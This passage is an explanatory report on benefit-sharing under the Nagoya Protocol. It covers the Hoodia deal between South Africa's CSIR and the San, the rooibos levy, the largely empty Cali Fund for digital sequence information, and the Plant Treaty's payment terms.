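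Mexico also moved down, after issuing rules in April 2026 on protecting drug-trial data and extending patents when the regulator causes delays. It issued them shortly before a joint review of its trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Vietnam became the first Priority Foreign Country in 13 years. USTR cited Vietnam's lack of progress in talks on a new trade agreement, but the five formal grounds all concern piracy, counterfeiting and enforcement against them, and none concerns medicines.

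## The Nagoya Protocol's contracts and what they have paid

TRIPS took some control over patents away from developing countries, while the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave them new control over the plants, animals and microbes within their borders. Until then, foreign botanists and drug companies had often collected samples without asking or paying the government, and a 1983 United Nations undertaking called plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind. Under the Convention, each state has sovereign rights over its genetic resources and decides who may have access to them. A user needs the state's prior informed consent and must negotiate mutually agreed terms, the contract that sets out the benefits.

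The Convention took effect in December 1993 and has 196 Parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). The United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology companies, signed it but never ratified it. Benefit-sharing is the third of the Convention's three objectives, after conservation and sustainable use, and for years it worked poorly. *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol*, from Germany's federal nature conservation agency (BfN), attributes this to restrictive rules in provider countries, a lack of compliance measures in user countries, and provisions that were vague and often voluntary. A provider country could pass a strict access law but had little power over a company once the sample was in a foreign laboratory.

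Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in October 2010 to fix this, and it took effect in October 2014. Its main addition was to require user countries to check that companies and researchers working there had obtained their material legally. The text, which Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office republished as *Nagoya Protocol* (2025), covers the "utilization" of genetic resources, meaning research and development on their genetic or biochemical composition. The Protocol therefore applies to analysing a spice to develop a skin cream, but not to importing it to sell as food.

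The Protocol sets no minimum royalty. Article 5 requires users to share benefits "in a fair and equitable way" and leaves the amount to each contract.

### From request to payment

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study the oil of a plant that grows in Cameroon. It applies first to Cameroon's competent national authority, the office that grants access. By March 2026, 105 of the Protocol's 142 Parties had such an office, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026). In their national reports, 74 Parties said they required consent for access, at least in some cases, and 21 said they had decided not to.

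If Cameroon agrees, its consent lasts a year, during which the company negotiates with whoever provides the plant. Where the law gives indigenous peoples or local communities the right to grant access, the company needs their consent too. The contract can take almost any form. One Ethiopian agreement provided for $50,000 upfront, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5 percent of net profits. A careful contract also covers what happens if the company passes the sample to someone else, or if academic research turns commercial.

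Cameroon then issues a permit. If it publishes the permit on the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House, the Protocol's public website, the permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The company can use the certificate in other member countries as evidence that it had consent and a contract.

Next, a checkpoint in France collects information from users about their consent, contracts and research. Each Party must designate at least one authority as a checkpoint. Some countries use patent offices, and others use customs services or research funders. In the European Union, users file one declaration at the research stage and another at the final stage of developing a product. The checkpoint can then publish a notice, called a communiqué, from which Cameroon learns that someone in France is using its plant.

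No international body collects the payment. Under Article 15 of the Protocol, France must see to it that users had consent and agreed a contract, but it does not have to make them pay what the contract says. EU rules also require users to exercise due diligence over the sharing of benefits. If the company still does not pay, Cameroon has to rely on the dispute clause in its contract, which may mean suing in a French court. The Protocol obliges France to allow such a lawsuit but does not cover Cameroon's legal fees.

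Few samples seem to go through the whole process. Governments had issued roughly 24,000 permits, some of them ordinary export permits, but the Clearing-House held only 6,269 certificates, from 34 Parties. Sixty-five Parties had a checkpoint, and in 33 of them it had received information from users. Fifteen Parties had published 371 communiqués, or about one for every 17 certificates. Some research never reaches the stage at which a user has to declare it, so not every certificate should lead to a communiqué. But a provider that relied on the Clearing-House would usually hear nothing more about its sample.

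### What countries reported receiving

When the Parties first reviewed the Protocol in 2018, the CBD Secretariat recorded the data on payments as inconclusive. Its 2026 analysis is the first to give a figure for how much money the Protocol has produced. The analysis draws mainly on the first national reports, which 96 of the 142 Parties had submitted by 9 March, and on separate reports under the Convention.

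Of the 74 Parties that require consent, 28 reported receiving monetary benefits. Twenty-three Parties reported amounts, totaling about $53 million since the Protocol took effect. India reported $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million, so these three received more than four-fifths of the total. Ten of the others received less than $100,000 each.

From October 2014 to March 2026, the $53 million averaged about $4.6 million a year for the whole world. The 20 countries outside the top three averaged around $37,000 a year each, which might pay for one or two officials to run the system.

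Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, made their own count from 103 national reports and found about $54 million in 22 countries. They put the yearly total at $6.2 million, because these countries' reports covered an average of 8.5 years. This is probably a better estimate of the annual rate than dividing the total by the Protocol's whole life, which treats years that nobody reported on as years without payments. But their total includes about $2 million that Brazil collected over about 25 years, starting long before the Protocol existed.

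Both totals are rough. The secretariat's $53 million is the midpoint between its lowest and highest readings of the reports, because some countries gave different amounts in different documents or used different currencies and periods. Many governments have no system for recording what they receive. South Korea withholds its figures to protect companies' trade secrets. South Africa left out money that companies paid directly to people who harvest plants. Ethiopia reported $71,022, which understates what its contracts were worth when it signed them because the exchange rate has changed.

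These gaps suggest the true total is higher, perhaps much higher. Even if it were ten times higher, it would be about $46 million a year for 142 Parties.

Some of the $53 million came from domestic companies, so the total does not show how much rich countries paid to poor ones. Bhutan's agreements include one with its own state medicine manufacturer. India's law applies to Indian businesses too, and in 2018 a court in the state of Uttarakhand upheld a demand for payment from Divya Pharmacy, an Indian maker of herbal medicines. Neither count separates foreign payments from domestic ones, so the amount that crossed a border could be much smaller than $53 million.

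India's lead nevertheless shows that a country can collect more than token amounts if it has a working system and a large industry to charge. India says its payments have benefited more than 10,000 local biodiversity committees. Costa Rica's experience suggests that the choice of industry matters too. Its first agreements, in the 1990s, were mostly with drug companies and produced little. In the past decade it has worked more with makers of cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, whose products reach the market sooner.

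### Comparing money with training and research

An annex to the Protocol lists ten kinds of monetary benefit and seventeen kinds of non-monetary benefit. The two categories overlap. Research funding counts as monetary and training as non-monetary, although a grant may pay for the training. Joint ownership of patents is on both lists.

Non-monetary benefits are much more common. Of the 74 Parties that require consent, 59 reported receiving them, about twice as many as reported money. The secretariat also counted how many Parties received each main type of benefit from access to genetic resources:

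| Benefit | Parties reporting it | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Access fees and upfront payments | 22 | When the user gets access |
| Research funding, grants and scholarships | 17 | During the research |
| Milestone payments, royalties and licence fees | 12 | Mostly if a product advances or sells |
| Information and research results | 56 | During or after the research |
| Scientific collaboration and joint publications | 51 | During the research |
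| Training and other capacity-building | 47 | During the research |
| Access to technology | 32 | During the research, or later under the contract |

Royalties are the benefit that could make a provider rich, but they are the least certain. The user has to find something useful, develop it, win approval for it if it is a medicine, and sell it at a profit. This can take decades, and most samples never yield a product. The San people of southern Africa, for example, had a claim to royalties on Hoodia, an appetite-suppressing plant, but companies abandoned the diet products that were supposed to generate them.

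The Ethiopian contract shows why a government might prefer a sure payment. Suppose the company had a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning $10 million in net profit from its product. A 3.5 percent royalty on that profit would be $350,000, but at those odds it would be worth only $3,500 on average, less than two years of the licence fee. The upfront payment of $50,000 would be worth far more. (The odds and the profit are only an illustration, and a better chance of a very successful product would change the answer.)

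Training and joint research also arrive early, and they don't depend on a sample becoming a product. The Spanish drug company PharmaMar, which looks for medicines in marine animals, has a partnership with the Comoros that includes training for divers, laboratory equipment and funding for doctoral students. Malawi received DNA sequencing equipment, and partner institutions paid for several of its students to take master's degrees and doctorates.

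Monetary benefits are much easier to count than non-monetary ones. An official can add up payments and compare them with a contract, and an auditor can check the sum. Non-monetary benefits have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. France identified 370 "actions" that resulted from them. Costa Rica counted 99 final research projects and 33 scientific publications since 2020, and India counted 395 access approvals that included capacity-building since 2017. A Party that got a copy of a research paper and a Party that got a laboratory both count towards the 59. Moon had the same problem with the reports on Article 66.2 of TRIPS.

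The two kinds of benefit also reach different people. Money can go to a government, a conservation fund or a community. Uruguay puts all of it into a national environment fund. Bhutan received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge and passed $29,096 directly to the community groups that had provided the knowledge and the plants. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that the administrator of Brazil's fund spent at least $315,000 on overheads between 2020 and May 2025, about 16 percent of everything Brazil reported receiving.

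Most non-monetary benefits go to universities, research centres, gene banks and students. A farming village that showed researchers how to use a plant may get nothing from a doctoral place in the capital. One exception is a project to commercialise East African sandalwood in Ethiopia, which created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity supply that gives the village of Lemat running water all day.

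Indigenous peoples and local communities have done worst overall. Of the 69 Parties that said they had such communities, only ten reported money from access to traditional knowledge, and 27 reported non-monetary benefits. Setting a high price does not necessarily help. Peru asks for 15 percent of net sales for access to traditional knowledge, and it told the secretariat that users found this too high, which may have made agreements harder to reach.

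Non-monetary benefits can reasonably be seen as a cheap substitute for money. A foreign scientist usually needs local colleagues who know the terrain, and sending them the results costs almost nothing. A company can therefore offer as a "benefit" things it would have done anyway, while keeping the patent and the profits. The provider may not be able to tell whether a promised training course was any good, and it would struggle to prove in court how much it had lost from a bad one. Morgera's warning about dependence also applies, since donated equipment may be useful only while the donor supplies parts and expertise.

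Many governments take the opposite view. They told the secretariat that people undervalue non-monetary benefits and that even a little access can build local skills. A country whose scientists can screen plants can judge what a sample might be worth, negotiate a better contract next time, or develop the product itself. Bhutan upgraded its laboratory with help from partners that included United Nations agencies, the University of Melbourne and the fashion company Chanel, and it launched nine products under its benefit-sharing rules in 2025. Some of that help was ordinary development aid, so Bhutan's progress wasn't due entirely to the Protocol.

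Which view is right depends mostly on the contract. The Comoros partnership includes equipment and doctoral funding, and the Comoros can check whether they arrived. A clause that promises to "share results" is worth far less. For a country with few scientists and little chance of a commercial discovery, a funded laboratory is probably a better deal than a royalty. But a country that supplies a plant with a proven market, as South Africa does with rooibos, would be unwise to accept training instead of a share of the sales.

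### Compliance costs and weak enforcement

Van Vooren and Gevrenova blame the small payments mainly on the design of the system. More than 100 countries have their own access laws, with different definitions and procedures. A company that uses material from many of them needs lawyers, tracking software and internal rules. In their experience, compliance costs a large company between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year, and a few spend more than $10 million. One or two such companies may therefore spend more on following the rules than all provider countries together report receiving.

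They also conclude that companies are trying to comply. But the cost figures come from the firm's own practice, and companies that ignore access laws are less likely to pay a law firm for advice on them. The firm represents drug, food and cosmetics companies, which would benefit from simpler rules. Companies would not automatically pass the savings from cheaper compliance on to provider countries.

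Still, the secretariat's own evidence supports much of the basic complaint. Only 30 Parties had published their application procedures on the Clearing-House. Users told governments that the information there was often out of date and that officials were slow to reply. Germany tried to check some cases with provider countries, got no answer, and had to drop proceedings in which someone may have broken the provider's law.

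Provider countries put more of the blame on user countries. Draft findings for the 2026 review, quoted in IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026), describe progress on monitoring as "limited and uneven". Some countries still worry that users will misuse their resources once these have left the country. Negotiations are also unbalanced, according to the findings, because many providers do not understand the user's business well enough to know what to ask for.

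The Parties had already made compliance and checkpoints a priority in their first review, a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. At that time, 29 of 105 Parties had a checkpoint.

Penalties are rare. Nineteen Parties said they had dealt with cases of non-compliance. Germany imposed fines in two cases and let other users produce the missing documents afterwards. Britain sent 12 letters of advice. These low numbers could mean that most users obey the rules, or that the authorities seldom catch those who don't. The reports cannot show which is true, because so few checkpoints receive information.

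But rich countries have carried out some of their duties. Of the Parties in the group that includes Western Europe, 94 percent had a checkpoint, compared with 35 percent in Africa and 27 percent in Asia and the Pacific. The larger gap is that checkpoints mainly cover consent and contracts, so a company can pass every check and later underpay its royalty. Companies can also do their research in the United States, which has no duties under the Protocol.

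Patent offices could help close part of this gap, because a company that expects to make money will usually apply for a patent. The Protocol does not require countries to use patent offices as checkpoints. A 2024 WIPO treaty would require patent applicants to disclose where a genetic resource came from, but it had not taken effect as of August 2026.

The complaints from companies and providers are partly about the same problem. According to the draft findings in the IIFB statement, countries that fear misuse abroad adopt more cautious access rules and build their own monitoring systems. Those rules raise the costs that companies complain about. If a provider could rely on French or German authorities to tell it when a sample led to a product, it would have less reason to demand as much before releasing the sample.

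Some of the shortfall has other causes. Many countries are still writing their laws, and several said they had received no money because nobody had asked for access or because every permit was for non-commercial research. Only 17 Parties said they had issued both commercial and non-commercial permits. Companies that did get commercial access may still be years away from having a product.

Users also have alternatives. The same species often grows in several countries, and a company can go to one that does not require consent. It may also find what it needs in an old collection, or work from digital sequence information without requesting a sample. A provider with a common plant therefore has little bargaining power, however well other countries enforce its contracts. Better enforcement and simpler procedures would increase payments, but they would not make an ordinary sample valuable.

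### The effect on non-commercial research

Most permits that governments have issued are for non-commercial research, such as identifying species or studying how they evolved. Researchers doing this work have no profits to share and rarely have a legal department. Under Article 8 of the Protocol, countries must encourage research that contributes to conservation, including by simplifying access for non-commercial purposes.

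Eighty-one Parties say they have created such conditions, but some said yes only because they do not regulate access at all. Others have made real changes. Malaysia lets non-commercial researchers sign a declaration instead of a full benefit-sharing agreement, charges them lower fees and decides their applications faster. It exempts some researchers at its own public institutions from needing a permit. Uruguay has an online form for members of its national research system and charges them no access fee.

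Researchers still regularly complain that the rules differ from country to country and that simple procedures are hard to find. A biologist who studies a group of frogs across six countries may need six permits and six contracts, all on a three-year grant. User countries also have their own rules. British officials did not have the staff to check 62,973 research projects by hand, so they built and ran an automated tool to identify those that might fall under the Protocol. The national reports include the number of permits researchers obtained, but not the projects they moved elsewhere or gave up, so the damage to science could be anywhere from minor to serious.

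Governments hesitate to relax the rules further because non-commercial research can turn commercial. A university team may collect a fungus to classify it and then discover that it kills bacteria. If the team signed only a simple declaration, the provider has to hope the team will come back to negotiate. A contract can require this, but monitoring is weak, so the provider may not learn of the discovery. In August 2026 delegates were still negotiating simplified procedures for non-commercial research, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

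Costa Rica, which has more experience than most countries, is considering a bill that would require consent only for commercial access. The bill would give up some control over samples that might later prove valuable. But non-commercial projects can also bring training, joint work and research results, which are the benefits provider countries report most often. A country that drives non-commercial researchers away to protect a possible royalty may therefore lose the benefits it was most likely to get.

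## The Hoodia agreement between South Africa's CSIR and the San

South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state institute, began studying Hoodia in 1963 because it wanted to tell the army which wild plants soldiers could safely eat. Hoodia is a succulent from the dry parts of southern Africa, and the San, one of the region's oldest peoples, have long eaten its stems to hold off hunger and thirst. Colonial botanists had recorded this use, and their books led the CSIR to the plant. Tests on mice suggested that it was a safe appetite suppressant, but the CSIR could not identify the active ingredients until it bought better equipment in 1986.

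In the mid-1990s the CSIR applied for a patent on using those ingredients to suppress appetite. In 1998 it gave an exclusive worldwide licence to Phytopharm, a small British company. Phytopharm then licensed the American drug company Pfizer to develop an obesity treatment. In 2001 Phytopharm reported that the extract had cut people's food intake by about 1,000 calories a day, though the trial had only 18 participants.

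Nobody had asked the San for permission. Rachel Wynberg, a South African researcher, found the patent in 1997 and began a campaign through the environmental group Biowatch, but the San learned of the patent only in 2001, when a British newspaper reported the story. The CSIR had told Phytopharm that the San, who number about 100,000, "no longer existed", according to Wynberg's *Hot air over Hoodia* (2010). The CSIR said it had always meant to share the benefits eventually and had not wanted to raise false hopes.

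### A share of the CSIR's share

When the CSIR and the San reached their agreement in 2003, South Africa had no law requiring the CSIR to pay the San anything. It passed one the next year. The bad publicity had pushed the CSIR into negotiating. The San considered challenging the patent, because their use of the plant was ancient and many of them found the idea of owning life abhorrent. But they were very poor and decided to ask for part of the income instead.

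In February 2002 the CSIR formally recognised the San as the source of the knowledge, and the San accepted that the CSIR alone owned the patent. The San then asked for 10 percent of the royalties, and the CSIR offered 3 percent. In March 2003 they settled on 6 percent of royalties and 8 percent of milestone payments, which are due when a product reaches agreed stages of development. WIPO's *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing* gives the same figures.

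Both percentages applied only to the money the CSIR received from Phytopharm, not to Pfizer's or Phytopharm's own profits. The table shows how little of the revenue from retail sales might have reached the San. Only the final 6 percent comes from the agreement, and the other rates are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers buy the product in shops | $100.00 |
| The manufacturer receives 60 percent of the retail price | $60.00 |
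| Phytopharm receives a 10 percent royalty from the manufacturer | $6.00 |
| The CSIR receives a quarter of Phytopharm's royalty | $1.50 |
| The San receive 6 percent of the CSIR's royalty | $0.09 |

On these assumptions, the San would get 0.15 percent of the manufacturer's sales. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, estimated in 2006 that the San would get between 0.03 and 1.2 percent of net sales. The top of that range looks too high, because the CSIR would have had to receive a fifth of all sales for the San to get that much.

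Even a tiny percentage could have been a lot of money for the San. Pfizer hoped for a $1 billion product, according to SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San*. If annual sales had reached that level, 0.15 percent would have been $1.5 million a year. The article also reported that the San could expect milestone payments of 8 to 12 million rand over four years, before any product went on sale. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, wrote in 2003 that the San would probably receive more than $1 million in the near future.

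### What the San received

Pfizer withdrew in July 2003, four months after the agreement. It had merged with another drug company, Pharmacia, and closed the division that was developing Hoodia. Pfizer said the trial results encouraged further study but that another organisation might be better placed to do it.

In December 2004, the consumer goods company Unilever became Phytopharm's new partner. It agreed to pay Phytopharm an initial £6.5 million, rising to £21 million if development went well, and planned to put Hoodia extract in its Slim Fast diet drinks. Growers planted about 300 hectares in South Africa and Namibia, and Unilever agreed to have a 750 million rand extraction plant built. In November 2008, Unilever abandoned the project because of concerns about the extract's safety and effectiveness. The CSIR later announced that it would lead development itself, with the San's support,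 but no product based on the patent reached the market.

The San therefore received no royalties from the CSIR. By May 2005 they had received about 569,000 rand, then worth roughly $90,000, from their 8 percent share of milestone payments. This was 5 to 7 percent of what they had been told to expect. In 2010 Wynberg put the total their trust had received at $100,000, or about $1 for every San person.

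Meanwhile, other companies were selling Hoodia without paying the San. The CSIR's patent covered the extract, so anyone could put the dried, ground plant into diet pills. Traders harvested 25 tons in 2004 and more than 60 tons a year by 2006, much of it illegally. Dried Hoodia sold for up to $200 a kilogram. Some sellers' advertising used pictures of the San or cited Phytopharm's trial. American regulators found that many of the products contained little or no Hoodia.

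The San tried to get a share of this trade too. In 2006 a group of South African growers agreed to pay 6 percent of the value of their sales, which raised about 176,000 rand ($22,000). A broader agreement the next year replaced this with a levy of 24 rand per kilogram of dried plant. The new agreement had paid nothing by 2009. The environment minister had not endorsed it, so officials could not enforce it, and many growers would not reveal how much they sold.

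### Who spoke for the San

Most San live outside South Africa, which was home to only about 8,500 of them at the time. Botswana had about 55,000, Namibia 35,000 and Angola 4,500. But the CSIR, a South African state body, did not want to negotiate with foreign organisations, so WIMSA, a regional San organisation, authorised the South African San Council to negotiate for the San of Namibia and Botswana as well. Three South African communities had founded the council in November 2001.

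The Nama, Damara and Topnaar of Namibia also had a claim, because they used Hoodia as food, drink or medicine. The San argued that they had been there first and had taught later arrivals about the plant, which is plausible but hard to prove. The CSIR wanted to deal with one party, so the San Council had to guarantee that it was the legal custodian of the knowledge. If another group proved a claim, the San would have to share their money with it. The 2007 agreement with the growers acknowledged the Nama and Damara, and the San later agreed to negotiate with Nama leaders.

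The San decided not to work out which of their communities had used Hoodia, because centuries of displacement had made this nearly impossible and the attempt might have divided them. Their trust, registered in 2005, was to give a quarter of its income to each of the San councils in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. It kept the remaining quarter for its own costs and for WIMSA. Because the three councils were to receive equal amounts, the share per San person was more than six times as large in South Africa as in Botswana.

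The trust could not pay individuals. To receive money, a community had to submit a budget and a plan, open a bank account through elected representatives and show that it could account for the spending. The CSIR and the South African government's science department each had a representative on the trust. These rules sensibly protected against theft and favouritism, but they required a lot of administration for $100,000. Wynberg wrote that distributing even this much was an immense challenge that diverted energy from other needs.

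### A landmark or a warning

South Africa's science minister, Ben Ngubane, said in 2003 that the agreement was about "doing the right thing". The CSIR, a state institute that had served the apartheid government for decades, had acknowledged that its invention began with San knowledge. The case also influenced the 2004 South African law that made benefit-sharing compulsory. Wynberg's 2016 article in The Conversation, *Justice is still not being done in the exploitation of indigenous products*, credits Hoodia with preparing the way for later agreements.

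The people who know the case best were involved in it. Wynberg had campaigned against the patent, and Roger Chennells was the San's lawyer. They edited a 2009 book on the case, *Indigenous Peoples, Consent and Benefit Sharing*, with the ethicist Doris Schroeder. They consider the recognition a real achievement but think the CSIR should have obtained consent before the research began. By 2001 the CSIR had already agreed terms with Phytopharm, so the San could bargain only over the CSIR's part of the income. *Sharing benefits fairly*, a chapter in the book, adds that the companies' need for a quick settlement put pressure on consultation within the community.

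Asking earlier may not have brought the San more money. When the CSIR filed its patent, the San Council did not exist, no law required payment and no newspaper was interested. The San later gained their leverage from the CSIR's failure to ask. Being asked earlier would still have let them refuse or insist on different terms, which matters regardless of how much they were paid.

Challenging the patent might not have brought the San more benefits either. Wynberg describes how people from the South African town of Alice successfully challenged the German company Schwabe's European patents on Pelargonium, a medicinal plant. The South African government then considered a permit that would send benefits to a local chief instead of the community that had brought the challenge.

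The bigger financial problem was that the San's income depended on one product. Even the 10 percent of royalties they first asked for would have brought them nothing. A larger payment at signing or a fixed annual fee would have helped. The San had also promised not to help anyone develop a competing product and not to ask Phytopharm or Pfizer for more. Wynberg objected to this exclusivity when nobody knew whether the Pfizer deal would last. She concluded that searching for useful plants is far more likely to build scientific skills than to reduce poverty.

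### The rooibos levy

In 2010 the San Council made its next large claim, for a share of the income from rooibos, which was already on the market. The National Khoisan Council, which represents Khoi and San groups, later joined the claim. According to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*, the industry eventually negotiated because it feared losing its licence to operate. The parties reached an agreement in March 2019.

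Rooibos processors pay a levy of 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, the price they pay farmers for the harvested tea. The levy is due whenever rooibos sells, so the San and Khoi do not have to wait for a discovery. However, they get nothing extra when shops raise their prices unless the farm-gate price rises too.

In her speech at the *Launch of Rooibos Traditional Knowledge Industry-Wide Benefit Sharing Agreement*, the environment minister, Barbara Creecy, expected the levy to raise about 12 million rand a year. The first payment, in 2022, was just over 12.2 million rand, which the South African government divided equally between a San trust and a Khoi trust. The payment was more than twenty times what the San had received in Hoodia milestone payments, although inflation accounts for some of the difference.

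*SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025) puts the levy at about $700,000 a year. South Africa reported income of $4.6 million from all its benefit-sharing agreements, which is a rough upper limit on what the levy had paid in total by then.

People still disagree about who should receive the money. Wynberg and colleagues report that small-scale rooibos farmers get only 5 percent of the benefits, which would be about $35,000 a year between them, and are also expected to contribute to the levy. These farmers descend from San and Khoi people, enslaved people and European settlers. They joined the agreement only through the National Khoisan Council, which some of them do not recognise as their representative. Others do not consider themselves Khoi or San, even though their families have grown rooibos for generations. Voices for BioJustice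 similarly argues in a policy brief that farmers, rural communities, researchers and companies helped build the industry along with the original holders of the knowledge.

Including everyone would have been difficult, because the talks took nine years even with two councils and the industry needed someone who could sign on behalf of many scattered communities. *The traditional knowledge of the Khoikhoi and San acknowledged*, by Natural Justice, the Khoisan council's lawyers, argues that the process gave these communities a way to organise. Someone also has to decide how to spend the money. A council representative told Cultural Survival that communities should submit business plans for lasting projects instead of asking for cash. This may make the benefits last longer, but it favours communities that already know how to write a business plan.

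The levy also leaves ownership of the industry unchanged. White-owned businesses, which the apartheid government subsidised and protected, still grow about 93 percent of rooibos, while indigenous farmers control less than 7 percent of the land and produce about 2 percent of the tea. Dawie De Villiers, legal director of the South African Rooibos Council, an industry body, told Michigan Public (2023) that the agreement had addressed the lack of compensation for the Khoi and San. That is fair with respect to payment for traditional knowledge, but many small farmers have a different grievance, over land and market access, which a 1.5 percent levy was unlikely to resolve.

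Producers of honeybush tea and buchu, a shrub used in medicines and fragrances, have begun to adopt the rooibos model. *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea* (Trapido, 2026) says the agreements for all three plants need greater transparency. Publishing each year's levy and the projects it paid for would at least let small farmers check what the councils did with the money.

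## Digital sequence information and the nearly empty Cali Fund

Companies sign Nagoya contracts because they have to ask for the samples they need, but a growing share of research no longer requires a sample. A laboratory can read the DNA of a plant or microbe as a long string of letters and store it in a database. Biodiversity negotiators call this digital sequence information. Three linked public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, hold much of the world's sequence data, and anyone can download it for free.

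Suppose a university team collects a soil bacterium in Kenya with the proper permit and publishes the sequence of one of its enzymes in an open database. A Danish detergent company looking for enzymes that work in cold water finds the sequence, orders a synthetic copy of the gene and inserts it into a microbe it already owns. The company has no contract with Kenya, so it owes no royalty. Kenya's contract with the university may forbid commercial use, but the company did not sign it. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) describes drug, biotechnology and cosmetics companies using open databases in this way, often very profitably.

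A provider could forbid researchers from uploading sequences, but journals generally require it, and scientists in poorer countries use the databases too. Contracts for each sequence would not work well because a company may compare millions of sequences from dozens of countries to design one product, and many older records do not give a country of origin.

Governments also disagreed about whether the existing rules covered sequence data. Many user countries read the Nagoya Protocol as applying only to physical material, but Brazil's 2015 law also covers information of genetic origin. The law can require payment of up to 1 percent of net revenue from a finished product.

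### The terms agreed in Montreal and Cali

In December 2022, in Montreal, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to create a multilateral mechanism for sequence data, including a global fund. The databases would stay open, and companies would pay out of their earnings instead of for access. Among other criteria, the Parties agreed that the mechanism should bring in more benefits than it costs and should not hinder research.

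They took almost two more years to agree on terms. According to Third World Network, they adopted the decision at about 7:30 a.m. on 2 November 2024, after an extended session in Cali, Colombia, shortly before the conference lost its quorum. IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development, considered the resulting Cali Fund the conference's most significant achievement.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) sets out the fund's terms. Companies in industries that depend on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant breeding, should pay 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue each year. This applies to companies whose three-year averages exceed two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases do not have to contribute.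 At least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

These terms avoid some of the problems that kept Nagoya payments small. Nobody has to trace a product back to a particular sample, and providers don't have to negotiate with companies that understand the business better. Payments would also start at once, because they depend on a company's total earnings rather than on whether one plant leads to a successful drug.

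The table shows what an invented company with revenue of $2 billion would owe under each formula.

| Result for the year | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of $300 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Profit of $60 million | $600,000 | $2 million |
| Loss | Nothing | $2 million |

If the company could choose the cheaper formula, it would pay $2 million in the good year, $600,000 in the poor year and nothing after a loss. The two formulas give the same amount when profit is 10 percent of revenue. A young biotechnology company can spend heavily on research for a decade without making a profit, so it could use sequence data all that time and owe nothing.

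The fund's designers said it might raise $1 billion a year, which would require 500 companies like this one, each having a good year.

But the decision only says that companies "should" pay, and the rates are indicative. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted at the time that the decision contained non-binding elements. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2025) records that the Nagoya Protocol's Parties only took note of the decision when they met in February 2025.

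### Why companies have not paid

The fund opened in February 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The Straits Times. The British companies Prozomix and TierraViva AI had paid $5,000 and $1,000 respectively, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085. Two others had together pledged another $3,571.

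The three contributors were probably not the companies governments had in mind. None was a large drug or cosmetics company. If Prozomix paid at the indicative rate, its $5,000 would correspond to revenue of $5 million or profit of $500,000, both far below the size limits.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI told AFP that the fund still depends very heavily on incentives and voluntary contributions. Without strong and consistent incentives across countries, she said, a company may ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so". The invented company could easily afford $2 million, which would be less than 1 percent of its profit in the good year, but its managers would have to explain to shareholders why they had paid when their rivals had not.

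Governments could remove this difficulty by making all companies pay. The 2024 decision invites them to take legal or administrative measures to encourage contributions, but Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had passed or was discussing such a law. The United States, which never ratified the Convention, is unlikely to be among the first. A European law could still apply to American companies by charging them on their sales in Europe, but that would probably cause a trade dispute.

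Companies also worry about paying twice. A contributor is supposed to receive a certificate showing that it has shared the benefits from its use of sequence data for that year. But the decision leaves national laws in place, so a company might pay the fund and then face a claim from Brazil for the same product. Companies want national authorities to accept the certificates.

The demand is reasonable, but it can explain only part of the shortfall. A certificate is valuable to a company that expects a country to make a claim against it. Most countries have no law on sequence data, or cannot enforce one against a foreign company, so many users face little risk of a claim. Better certificates would make payment more attractive mainly to companies that sell in countries with strict laws.

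The drug industry objects to the design itself. Guilherme Cintra, of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and "relies on inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines". The industry has a point about the basis for payment. Much drug research uses human genetic data, which the Convention does not cover, and a company owes the same percentage whether it built a product around a plant gene or only checked a few sequences.

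Charging only for products that use sequence data would answer this objection. If those products brought in a quarter of the hypothetical company's revenue, it would owe $500,000 instead of $2 million. But someone would have to decide which products count, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The 2024 terms based payments on total earnings largely to avoid that dispute.

Landry cautioned that one cannot tell from the small sum alone whether the mechanism has failed. Twenty months is a short time for a new international fund, and companies could not yet get a settled form of certificate. But a company that disliked the details could have paid a reduced amount while it argued for changes, and almost none did. Payment is voluntary, so companies lost nothing by waiting for better terms.

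### The Plant Treaty's binding contract

The 2001 treaty on crop genetic resources, usually called the Plant Treaty, is an earlier test of whether requiring companies to pay would raise more money. Under the standard contract that governments adopted in 2006, a company must pay if it uses seed from the shared system to breed a new variety and then restricts others from using that variety for research and breeding. It owes 1.1 percent of sales of that variety after a 30 percent deduction, which is 0.77 percent of sales, or $77,000 on sales of $10 million.

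A company can avoid the payment without breaking the contract. Patents usually restrict further breeding, but plant breeders' rights, another common form of protection, generally allow it, and a company that relies on them is only encouraged to pay. A company can also breed from its own collection or obtain seed elsewhere. Even when a company owes money, the payment may come only after it has spent ten years or more developing the variety.

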